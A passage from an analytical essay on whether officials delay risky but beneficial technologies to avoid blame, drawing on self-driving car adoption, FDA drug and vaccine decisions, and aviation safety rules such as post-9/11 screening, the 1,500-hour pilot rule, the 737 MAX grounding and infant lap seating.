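| Wait until year 11 | 0 | 35,600 | 35,600 |
| Release in year 1, then a ban from year 4 to year 15 | 900 | 9,700 | 10,600 |

Most of the advantage of early release comes in the second decade, when the vehicles are equally safe under both policies but early release has put far more of them on the road. The result therefore depends on adoption starting slowly and growing steadily. If everyone could switch in year 11, the advantage would be much smaller. The result also depends on the vehicles being safer at the start, which is hard to prove for deaths, and on their continuing to improve.

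The last row assumes that an early crash leads to a ban, after which adoption has to start again. In this example, a ban of eight years or more makes early release worse than waiting. A governor who expects other politicians to overreact to the first death could therefore be minimising expected harm by delaying a technology that is only slightly safer than human drivers. Someone who simply wants to avoid blame could use the same argument.

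### Who gets the blame for a crash?

Whether politicians overreact depends partly on whom the public blames. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever had made an error, but placed less blame on the machine when both had. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries might therefore be too lenient with manufacturers.

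Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found the opposite bias in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, which compared automated vehicles with human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. Participants assigned less blame when the situation was hard, but they blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver even when the situation was harder for the vehicle.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would use one. The 4,566 participants in their three studies wanted it to be far safer than the average driver. This was partly because most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than average seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Participants also distrusted algorithms, and both attitudes proved hard to change.

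The three sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they covered different questions. Awad and colleagues' findings apply to cars with a person at the wheel, like the one that killed Herzberg, and in that case the human operator received much of the blame. A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. Franklin and colleagues' result suggests that people will then judge the machine more harshly than they would a person, and may go on to ask who allowed it on the road. A governor who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to insist on a human behind the wheel, even where the car would be safer without one.

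## What do decisions on drugs and vaccines show?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, so when an approved drug injures people, critics can point to the FDA's decision. Carmakers need no such approval, so a fatal crash can rarely be traced to a regulator's decision.

The FDA can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by rejecting or delaying one that does more good than harm. As with the medical AI system in the earlier example, families can often trace a death to an approved drug, but the families of patients who die waiting for a good one rarely think of the regulator.

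*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), a case study of American drug regulation, reports what Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, told senators in 1974. He said Congress had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that the agency could not count them, but he could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Officials could easily conclude from this that delay was safe for them.

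### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. It never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, insisted that the company had not tested it properly. But the law let companies give patients unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, including 624 who were pregnant, and ten babies had birth defects. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

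Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, and President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in March 1962 to require proof that drugs work. Senators had weakened Kefauver's bill by the time the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July. Congress then passed a stronger version unanimously, and Kennedy signed it in October.

Under the 1938 law, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and its application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it. The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked. They also gave the FDA control over experiments on people and required the subjects' consent.

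Only part of this law addressed the disaster. The rules on experiments would have protected the Americans who received thalidomide without knowing that it was experimental. But a company could have met the requirement to prove effectiveness, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative. The FDA had also already kept the drug off the market under the old law. Congress behaved as the theory predicts, moving quickly on a stalled proposal after a vivid event frightened the public. Kennedy doesn't fit the theory, because he had asked for the main reform four months before the story broke.

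### What did the amendments cost?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the 1962 law affected consumers. He reasoned that if companies' exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Demand hardly changed in the four years after a drug's launch, so he concluded that the law had prevented little waste. Demand for new drugs was lower after 1962, which he attributed to limits on what companies could tell doctors. To measure lost innovation, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to forecast how many drugs companies would have launched without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

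| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Peltzman's estimate a year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | $100 million gain |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | $300 million to $400 million loss |
| Less competition, and so higher prices | $50 million loss |
| Overall | $250 million to $350 million loss |

Peltzman was less certain about safety, but thought the public would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide to get major new treatments sooner.

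Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that this method attributed the effects of other changes after 1962 to the law. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries, and thalidomide itself had made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. They therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, they roughly doubled the research cost of each new American drug.

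Their statistical models gave a similar increase, of 1.8 to 2.3 times. They meant this estimate to be cautious, because they treated Britain's whole decline as unrelated to regulation even though Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963. So Peltzman was probably right that the law discouraged innovation, but wrong to hold it responsible for the entire fall. A higher cost per drug does not show that the law did more harm than good, because that depends on what the missing drugs would have done for patients.

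At Senate hearings in 1973, Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one important drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but declined to defend them because he was not a pharmacologist and his estimate also covered drugs that nobody had developed. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, the kind of harm that slow approval avoids, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use.

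The FDA's own record also gave little support for delay. It approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because a single sceptical official could block them. When managers moved sceptical reviewers to other jobs and approvals resumed, Congress investigated the managers. According to Seidman, a 1977 government report found that they had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods because they believed approval should be easier, not because the industry controlled them. They could have avoided this blame by leaving the reviewers in their jobs.

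### Reputation as a rival explanation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, offers the main alternative to blame avoidance in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. In Carpenter's account, the agency's power comes from its image of competence and vigilance among the people it depends on, including legislators, doctors, scientists and companies. This image has let the FDA regulate a powerful industry and resist attempts to limit its authority. It also limits the agency's choices, because a decision that damaged the image would weaken the agency. "People believe that the agency has kept them safe," Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010).

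Both theories predict caution about approving drugs. Approving a dangerous drug damages the FDA's image and attracts blame, whereas the agency can correct a delay by approving the drug later. The theories differ more clearly on discretion. In Weaver's theory, politicians sometimes give up the power to decide so that nobody can blame them. The reputation theory predicts that an agency will keep that power, as the FDA has done for decades.

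But the FDA has also shared responsibility for individual decisions. From the early 1970s it increasingly used outside advisory committees, and one official admitted that this was partly to spread a responsibility too heavy for the agency to bear alone. The FDA seems to have wanted to keep its authority while sharing responsibility for how it used it.

Reputation theory has the same weakness as blame avoidance, because an official can defend almost any decision as good for the agency's image. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised much of the book's history but found the book less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. The theory also applies less well to presidents than to the FDA, because the FDA lives with its reputation for decades and a president needs a good one only until the next election or two.

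### The best error rate for each disease

A useless drug can pass a trial by luck, and an effective one can fail by bad luck. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, however serious the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the chance would have to be to minimise the total harm to patients. The 2015 version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, shows how the calculation works:

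1. *Measure the harm from a useless drug.* Data on injuries from medical treatment put the average harm from side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death.
2. *Measure the harm from missing a good drug.* This is the severity of the disease, which combines deaths with years of disability and divides them by the number of people affected. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
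3. *Assume that the drug has a 50% chance of working.* If it does not work, assume that it still has side effects.
4. *Add the harm done by the trial.* Some volunteers take a useless drug, and a larger trial delays a good drug for everyone.
5. *Choose the number of volunteers and the pass mark that minimise expected harm.*

The trial's score is the difference between treated and untreated patients, measured in standard errors. If *d* is the score that an effective drug would get on average, the best pass mark is

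*d*/2 − ln(severity ÷ harm from side effects)/*d*

For pancreatic cancer, *d* is about 2.83 in the best trial and severity is about ten times the harm from side effects. The pass mark is therefore 1.42 − 0.82, or 0.60, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would pass by luck a little more than a quarter of the time. For prostate cancer, side effects do more harm than the average case of the disease, so the logarithm is negative and the pass mark rises to 2.25.

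| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS, with the treatments of 2010 | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the 2015 version, the usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The 2019 article gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

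The results depend heavily on the chance that a drug works. If that chance is 60% instead of 50%, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%. By the same formulas, if only one drug in five worked, the rate would fall to about 7%, still well above 2.5%. The FDA has since drafted guidance on trials that use earlier evidence in this way. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the guidance's treatment of this evidence as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief. The error-rate calculation leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

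A regulator who feared blame would be strict about drugs for dying patients, as the FDA is by this measure. It would be even stricter about drugs for milder diseases, where a death from side effects is more shocking, but the FDA's standard for those drugs is too lenient by the same measure. Applying one threshold to every disease looks more like habit than fear of blame. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that researchers borrowed these thresholds from other fields, particularly manufacturing. A fixed threshold may still protect officials, because nobody can accuse them of choosing it for a particular drug.

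### AIDS and the victims of delay

People with AIDS in the 1980s knew which drugs were in trials and knew they would probably die before the trials ended. Many were young, lived in a few large cities and had friends willing to protest. The activist group ACT UP, formed in New York in March 1987, made faster approval one of its main demands. On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some carrying cardboard gravestones that blamed the agency for deaths.

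Eight days later, the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses after fewer trials. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug on early evidence, such as a change in blood counts, while testing continues. In 1996 the agency approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made HIV treatable, in 42 days.

The theory predicts this when a group of patients can trace the harm from delay to an official. In an earlier, less famous case, interest from Congress seems to have helped L-dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, win approval. Political pressure can therefore speed up a regulator or slow it down, depending on which victims people can see.

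However, the protests cannot explain all of the change. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in the same month that ACT UP formed, and within four months of the company's application. The 1988 rules were also under way before the demonstration. Vice President George H. W. Bush, who was running for president that year, had asked for them as head of a White House task force on regulation. Someone who cared only about expected harm would have hurried too, because AIDS killed almost everyone who developed it. Its severity at the time was probably closer to the table's figure for pancreatic cancer than to its figure for HIV in 2010.

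The AIDS activists also helped people who had not protested, because the new rules covered other deadly illnesses. Companies later used accelerated approval mostly for cancer drugs. If officials write a rule broadly, their effort to avoid blame from a visible group can also reduce harm to an invisible one.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its decisions. It later promised to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The deadlines gave officials a reason to fear being slow, because companies and Congress could count every one they missed.

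Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that decisions bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe warning on the label. These events are rare, so the estimates were imprecise, and the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

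The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. One of its officials pointed out that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That leaves few other drugs for comparison. Carpenter's revised analysis still found a link between approval just before the deadline and later safety problems. A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, also found one. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that finding too, in *Time Enough for Safety*.

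A Cato Institute (2021) research brief on similar rushes at the end of months and years estimated losses of $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. It argues that even if the FDA is generally too cautious, relaxing its standards only for drugs near a deadline is a poor remedy. A missed deadline is visible immediately, while a safety problem may take years to appear. If the disputed link is real, fear of blame for missed deadlines led the agency to approve drugs with safety problems, the error it is supposed to fear most.

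### Presidents, prime ministers and vaccines

An appointed agency or Congress made most of these decisions. In May 2020 President Donald Trump's administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $10 billion to develop Covid-19 vaccines and manufacture them before trials had shown that they worked. The government would have to throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed, but it would save months on any that succeeded.

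Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November and accused FDA officials of holding it up. In October the agency told companies to monitor at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying for authorisation. The White House had delayed this guidance, and Trump called the guidance a political hit job. Pfizer announced its results six days after the election, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. That morning Trump publicly told the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to stop playing games. The *Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to authorise the vaccine that day or resign, which Hahn denied.

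Trump pressed the FDA to authorise a Covid vaccine quickly, the opposite of a regulator's reluctance to approve. By December 2020 Covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day and opponents blamed him for the deaths, so delay was a greater political risk to him than haste. He also wanted credit for the vaccine. Someone trying only to minimise harm would have hurried too, so the case cannot show which motive mattered most. The FDA's resistance fits Carpenter's theory, since a rushed authorisation could have damaged trust in the agency and in the vaccine.

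On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, after six women who received it developed rare blood clots in the brain together with low platelet counts. One of them had died. Doctors had given more than 6.8 million doses, so the rate of known cases was below one in a million. The White House said that the agencies had made the decision and informed it the night before, and stressed that the vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the COVID-19 doses given so far.

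The agencies ended the pause on 23 April and added a warning. By then they knew of 15 cases, including three deaths, and the rate among women under 50 was seven per million doses. The CDC compared the risk with the benefit of giving a million doses:

| Women who receive the vaccine | Clotting cases expected | Covid deaths prevented | Hospital admissions for Covid prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 49 | 7 | 6 | 297 |
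| Aged 50 and over | 1 | 394 | 2,454 |

About one in five cases of the clots was fatal, so the vaccine prevented more deaths than it caused among both younger and older women. The margin was small for younger women, who could take a different vaccine. For older women without quick access to another vaccine, a pause could do real harm. But the agencies had a good reason to act, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse, and doctors needed to know. The pause also led doctors to report more cases.

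The pause's effect on confidence is harder to judge. In an April KFF poll, 46% of Americans were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, against 69% for each of the other two. Daily vaccinations also fell after mid-April, but many of the people most eager for a vaccine had already had one by then, so the fall does not show how many people the pause put off.

European leaders had faced a similar choice a month earlier over the AstraZeneca vaccine. On 15 March Germany suspended it after seven cases of brain clots among 1.6 million people vaccinated. President Emmanuel Macron announced a suspension in France the same day, and Italy followed, although the European Medicines Agency still believed the benefits outweighed the risks. Germany's health minister said he was following expert advice. But the head of Italy's medicines agency told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that Italy's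 decision was political, because other countries had already stopped. All three resumed within days of the European agency's review.

Italy's suspension is the clearest case here of elected leaders choosing caution to avoid blame. Once Germany had stopped, any government that continued would have been alone in answering for the next death. Weaver calls the strategy of following others in this way jumping on the bandwagon. Macron and the Italian government were reacting to little new evidence from their own countries, and people were dying of Covid while the two governments waited.

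### Sarepta's gene therapy

In 2025 the FDA faced identifiable victims on both sides. Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, had overruled the agency's own reviewers to approve it in 2023, after years of campaigning by families, and so accepted a risk that could be traced to him.

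Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and a man died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy. The dispute then moved quickly:

- *18 July.* The FDA asks Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refuses to stop supplying patients who can walk.
- *21 July.* Sarepta agrees to a temporary halt.
- *28 July.* The FDA recommends resuming treatment for patients who can walk, after concluding that the recent death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy.
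- *29 July.* Vinay Prasad, the official responsible for gene therapies, leaves the agency after conservative activists attack him.
- *9 August.* Prasad returns.

Politico reported that Trump had ordered Prasad's removal over the objections of the health secretary and the FDA commissioner. This is better evidence of Trump's role in the dismissal than of his role in the decision on shipments, which the FDA had announced a day earlier. In November the agency restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most serious warning, for liver failure. The new limits would have excluded both boys who had died from liver failure, so the final rule fits the aim of reducing harm quite well.

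If the reports are right, Trump intervened against the official who had been cautious. He had already shown a preference for speed in 2018, when he signed the Right to Try Act, which lets people with life-threatening illnesses seek some experimental drugs without the FDA's permission. Families who wanted the therapy were organised and had influential supporters, but ideology and loyalty may explain Trump's choice just as well as fear of blame does.

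### From agencies to presidents

An agency's caution is a poor guide to a president's, because critics judge the FDA by the drugs it lets through, while voters can hold a president responsible for an epidemic or a weak economy. The agency also gives the president someone to blame. A president can demand faster approval, claim credit when a drug succeeds, and leave officials to explain a fatal side effect. Warp Speed and the Sarepta dispute fit this pattern. The Johnson & Johnson pause shows that a White House can leave an unwelcome decision to experts when little depends on it.

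The FDA's record therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about elected executives, namely that officials who must approve a product often have reason to delay it when critics can name its victims. An elected leader becomes cautious for the same reason when personally responsible for the approval, or when other leaders have already stopped the product. A president who took charge of vetting AI models would be much closer to that position than one who left it to an agency.

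## What do rules for air travel show?

It is hard to tell what patients do instead when officials keep a drug off the market, but when officials or fear keep people off planes, many of them drive, which is far more dangerous. Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles (Gigerenzer, 2006, *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*). A rule meant to make flying safer can therefore lead to deaths if it also makes flying slower, more expensive or more frightening.

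### Driving after September 11

In October 2001, a month after hijackers crashed four planes, American air travel was 20% lower than a year earlier. In his first study of the effects, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tested whether people who avoided flying had died on the road instead. He compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months from 1996 to 2000 and found 353 more in 2001, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*.

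The 2006 study covered the 12 months after the attacks. Before the attacks, Americans were driving 0.9% more miles than in the previous year, a normal increase. The increase then jumped to about 3% and stayed there until September 2002, before falling to 0.5%. At first it was largest on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips. Fatal crashes exceeded the five-year average in every one of the 12 months. After allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 extra fatal crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

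Other estimates are higher. One projected the trend from the first eight months of 2001 and found 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months alone. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and trends over time, and found a similar monthly rate of 327 extra deaths in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all.

It is less clear that fear of flying caused these deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to Gigerenzer's first study, warned of an ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. National totals cannot show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. Most of the estimated 1,018 extra deaths were on local roads, where few people drive instead of flying.

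A later test compared the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Driving increased more in states near New York, where people had probably been more frightened. It also increased more in states with more miles of highway per person, and this effect was stronger. Deaths tended to rise more where driving had risen more. This supports Gigerenzer's explanation, although it still relies on group data. Deaths per mile driven also rose by 4.2% in late 2001, after falling in the same months of the two previous years. Extra miles alone cannot explain that, so some people may have driven worse under stress.

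If Gigerenzer's estimate is right, fear caused more than half as many deaths as the attacks themselves, which killed roughly 3,000 people. Slovic's dread factor matters even to a president who cares only about expected harm, because preventing a hijacking also prevents the deaths that would follow when frightened people changed how they travelled.

### Screening every bag

The response to the attacks also led people to drive. Less than ten weeks after September 11, President George W. Bush signed a law that ordered the government to take over passenger screening and screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002. Until then, airlines had screened about 5% of them.

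Airports began screening bags at different times, so *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) could compare those that had started with those that had not. Screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of less than 500 miles from those airports, where driving is easiest, the number fell by about 16%. Passengers changing planes did not have to queue for screening, and their numbers did not fall. The paper roughly estimates that more than 100 travellers who drove to avoid the inconvenience died on the road.

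A bomb on one full airliner could kill more people than that, so the screening may still have been worthwhile. But most of the harm seems to have been avoidable. By the end of 2003, seven airports had put the machines behind the check-in counter, where they did not delay passengers. Most others made passengers carry their bags to a separate screening area. The deadline is a more likely explanation for this arrangement than officials wanting voters to see the precautions, because building machines into a baggage system takes longer than standing them in a lobby.

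### More flight hours after the Colgan crash

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air plane stalled and crashed on its way into Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to the stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of pushing it down. The victims' families campaigned for stricter rules, and Congress unanimously passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which President Obama signed.

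The act gave airlines three years to ensure that all their pilots held the highest grade of licence, which generally requires 1,500 hours of flying. First officers, the junior pilots on a crew, could previously qualify with as few as 190 hours, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. ALPA (2026), the main American pilots' union, says regional airlines often hired pilots with 250 hours.

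Both Colgan pilots had flown more than 1,500 hours, so a 1,500-hour minimum would not have disqualified either of them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, had not recommended such a minimum. William Voss, who led the independent Flight Safety Foundation, warned in 2010 that airlines might have to turn down excellent pilots who had too few hours.

The evidence that the rule helped is weak. Supporters point out that for almost 16 years after the Colgan crash, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. But more than four of those years passed before the rule took effect in August 2013. The same law also required better training in recognising and recovering from stalls, which addressed the mistake that caused the crash. Researchers who studied the training records of thousands of new regional pilots found that the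 kind of training pilots had beforehand predicted success better than their total flight hours.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, also saw little connection between the requirement and safety. It put the cost at $1.5 billion and the benefits at $23 million, according to the American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety*. The government's car regulator was valuing a life at $6.1 million. At that value, the rule would have to save about 246 lives, or prevent about five crashes like Colgan's, to cover its cost. According to AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025), the cost falls mainly on regional airlines and on trainees, who need an extra $80,000 to $100,000 or more to qualify. The FAA softened the rule by accepting fewer hours from military pilots and graduates of approved degree programmes.

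Officials dealt with other problems at Colgan more slowly. PBS's *FAA misses deadline for implementing pilot fatigue and training rules* describes exhausted pilots who slept in crowded "crash pads" and felt pressure to fly when they thought it unsafe. Congress told the FAA to write rules on fatigue and training, and the agency missed the deadlines. The FAA could not delay the flight-hour requirement, because Congress had written it into the law. A number of hours is easy to check and to explain to grieving families, which made it attractive to legislators who wanted to avoid blame. Some of them probably also believed that more experience makes better pilots.

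### The Boeing 737 MAX

President Trump made the next decision himself, over the judgement of his own regulator. It followed two crashes of the same new airliner:

- *29 October 2018.* A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people.
- *7 November 2018.* The FAA orders airlines to tell pilots what to do if a faulty sensor causes the plane's software to push the nose down.
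- *December 2018.* FAA staff estimate that without a repair, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency lets it keep flying while Boeing rewrites the software.
- *10 March 2019.* An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people.
- *11 and 12 March 2019.* China grounds the plane, followed by the European Union and many other governments. The FAA says its review gives no basis for doing the same.
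- *13 March 2019.* Canada grounds the plane, citing satellite data that suggest a link between the crashes. A few hours later, Trump announces that the United States will ground it too.

Grounding the MAX after its second vivid disaster was also the safe choice. If a normal modern airliner has one fatal crash in every 5 million flights, and the MAX had made about 500,000 flights by then, the chance of two or more crashes by bad luck alone would be about 1 in 200. The second crash also showed that instructions to pilots were not enough. The FAA wanted proof of a common cause before acting, but a regulator minimising expected harm would not have waited for it while more than 300 of the planes were still carrying passengers. The FAA then kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months.

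Grounding the plane also caused few extra road deaths, because most passengers could take another airliner. By contrast, many of those who avoided flying altogether in 2001 had to drive or stay at home.

Fear of blame probably still influenced Trump. By 13 March almost every other government had grounded the plane, so he would have had to answer nearly alone for a third crash. Italy's leaders were in the same position when they suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, but in their case following other governments probably did harm. Boeing's chief executive had telephoned Trump on 12 March to say that the MAX was safe, so Trump was probably not trying to please the company.

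The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was an informative study that got no headlines. It led to a software project, while a widely publicized crash led to a grounding within three days. The FAA, rather than Trump, made the earlier choice, and it had its own reason to hesitate, because grounding a plane it had recently approved would draw attention to its own mistake.

### Babies on laps

US airlines let children under two travel on a parent's lap without a ticket. The NTSB recommended in 1995 that everyone on board be restrained during take-off and landing, and a White House commission also wanted to make child seats compulsory. *Restraint use on aircraft* (2001), a policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics, made the same recommendation and noted that the exemption was inconsistent with every other US rule on safe travel for young children.

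The FAA had told Congress in 1995 that requiring child seats on planes would prevent at most five deaths of young children in crashes over ten years, but would cause 82 more deaths than it prevented because some parents would drive to avoid buying another ticket. The chairman of the House Subcommittee on Aviation raised the same possibility at a hearing on child seats. The NTSB thought the FAA had exaggerated the number of families who would switch to driving, and the pediatricians said that no data supported the argument.

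Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, avoided guessing how many families would drive. They worked out how many would have to do so before the rule did more harm than good:

1. *Find the risk that seats could reduce.* From 1982 to 2001, American airlines had 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings. About 30% of these were in crashes that somebody survived, and Newman and colleagues assumed that a child seat would help only in those.
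2. *Estimate what the seats would save.* They assumed that a child on a lap was 2.5 times as likely to die in such a crash as one in a child seat. With about 6.5 million boardings a year by children under two, the seats would save about 0.4 lives a year.
3. *Estimate the risk of driving.* Each boarding a family gave up would mean about 300 more miles by car. Parents of small children drive more safely than average, so their risk of death was about 0.3 times the usual one.
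4. *Compare the two.* By these figures, a million boardings in a child seat would save about 0.06 lives. If families replaced a million boardings with driving, about two people would die on the road and about 0.8 fewer would die in the air.

A family that switched would therefore add roughly 20 times as much risk as a child seat would remove, and the rule would increase deaths if more than about one family in 20 drove. The exact figure depends on the assumptions:

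| Assumption | Share of families who could switch before deaths rose |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.4% |
| Each boarding replaced by 200 miles of driving instead of 300 | 13% |
| Driving risk a fifth of the national average | 12% |
| Driving risk equal to the national average | 1% |

The FAA's economic model predicted that about 20% would drive, which is higher than all of these figures. Even if nobody drove, at $200 a ticket each life saved would cost about $1.3 billion.

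In August 2005 the FAA decided not to require child safety seats for children under 2. By the agency's count, the seats could have prevented three deaths in 25 years, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). The NTSB's acting chairman objected that crews had to put away coffee pots for take-off but did not have to secure infants. The board later rated the FAA's response unacceptable, according to the aviation news service AIN (2007). The exemption remains in force, and Kaufman's *Allow Carriers on Planes* (2026) praises it as a rare example of a regulator counting all the consequences.

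This decision is strong evidence against the idea that officials always put traceable deaths first. *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes* (Bishai, 2003), an editorial published with the study, observed that nobody in aviation safety would be haunted by the photograph of a baby who died in a car because the parents could not afford another plane ticket. A baby who died on a parent's lap in a plane crash would be identifiable. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the writer Wesley Smith accused the FAA of protecting "theoretical children driving in cars" at the expense of real ones.

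Fear of blame could still have played a part. Requiring seats for infants would have annoyed parents every year, and they would have known whom to blame for the price of the ticket, while an infant death that a seat could have prevented happened only about once in eight years. The FAA is also run by appointees, and no president had to defend its decision personally. The White House commission, which was closer to an elected leader, had recommended requiring the seats.

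### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within two days. In March, at the NTSB's urging, it permanently closed the part of the helicopter route that passed under the approach to the runway.

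The FAA already had data that could have led it to do this earlier. NTSB investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of them, or about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Because nobody had died, the FAA left the warnings in a database. In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed the route too close to the runway's approach path and had not acted on the evidence of danger.

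This fits the prediction that officials neglect a danger until something visible happens, although these officials again worked at an agency, and presidents do not normally hear about helicopter routes. Overwork and poor use of data could explain the neglect just as well as fear of blame does.

Trump's first response was to blame others. The day after the collision, ten days into his second term, he suggested without evidence that diversity policies under Presidents Obama and Biden had lowered standards in air traffic control, and he ordered a review of the FAA's hiring. This was reactive blame avoidance, since the investigation had barely begun.

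Congress moved more slowly than it had after Colgan. In July 2025 it provided $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control, a programme that went well beyond this accident. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots where other aircraft are. The NTSB had first recommended such equipment in 2008. But in November 2026 flight attendants and victims' families were still lobbying Congress to pass the strongest parts of that bill and a second one, the ALERT Act, according to the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly* (2026). Almost two years after 67 people died near the Capitol, Congress had not enacted a new safety law, despite the families' lobbying and support from both parties.

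### How investigating each crash made flying safer

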